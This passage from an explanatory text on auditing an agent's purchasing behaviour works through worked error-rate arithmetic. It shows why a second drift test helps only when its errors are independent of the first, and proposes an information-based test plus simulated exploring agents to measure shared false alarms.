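A second test can help a lot if its errors are independent of the first test's. With the same error rates, it would confirm 81 of the 90 correct verdicts and about 25 of the 495 false ones, so a verdict supported by both tests would be right about 77% of the time. But requiring both tests to agree would miss 19 of the 100 periods with drift, compared with 10 for the first test alone.

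Two tests that share a noise model do not have independent errors. Suppose that in 4% of the periods without drift, the agent explores in a way that neither test allows for, which always triggers both. Suppose also that each test has a total false alarm rate of 5%, and that the remaining false alarms are independent. Both tests would be wrong together in about 397 periods. A verdict of drift supported by both would be right only 17% of the time, barely better than with one test.

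Collecting new orders would not solve this problem, because both tests would go wrong in the same way again. If the preference statistic and the changing-reward model both assume Boltzmann choice, random picks can distort the results of both. A better second test is to give the agent information about the suppliers and observe how it responds, which requires no formula for the agent's randomness. This test can also fail, for example when an agent ignores what it reads, but such failures have little to do with the shape of the noise.

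An auditor can use the simulated agents that only explore to estimate how often two tests raise the same false alarm. If each test has a 5% false alarm rate on these agents and their errors are independent, both should report drift in about 0.25% of the simulated records. If both report it in 4%, requiring the two tests to agree lowers the false alarm rate only from 5% to 4%, so the second test adds little protection against false alarms.
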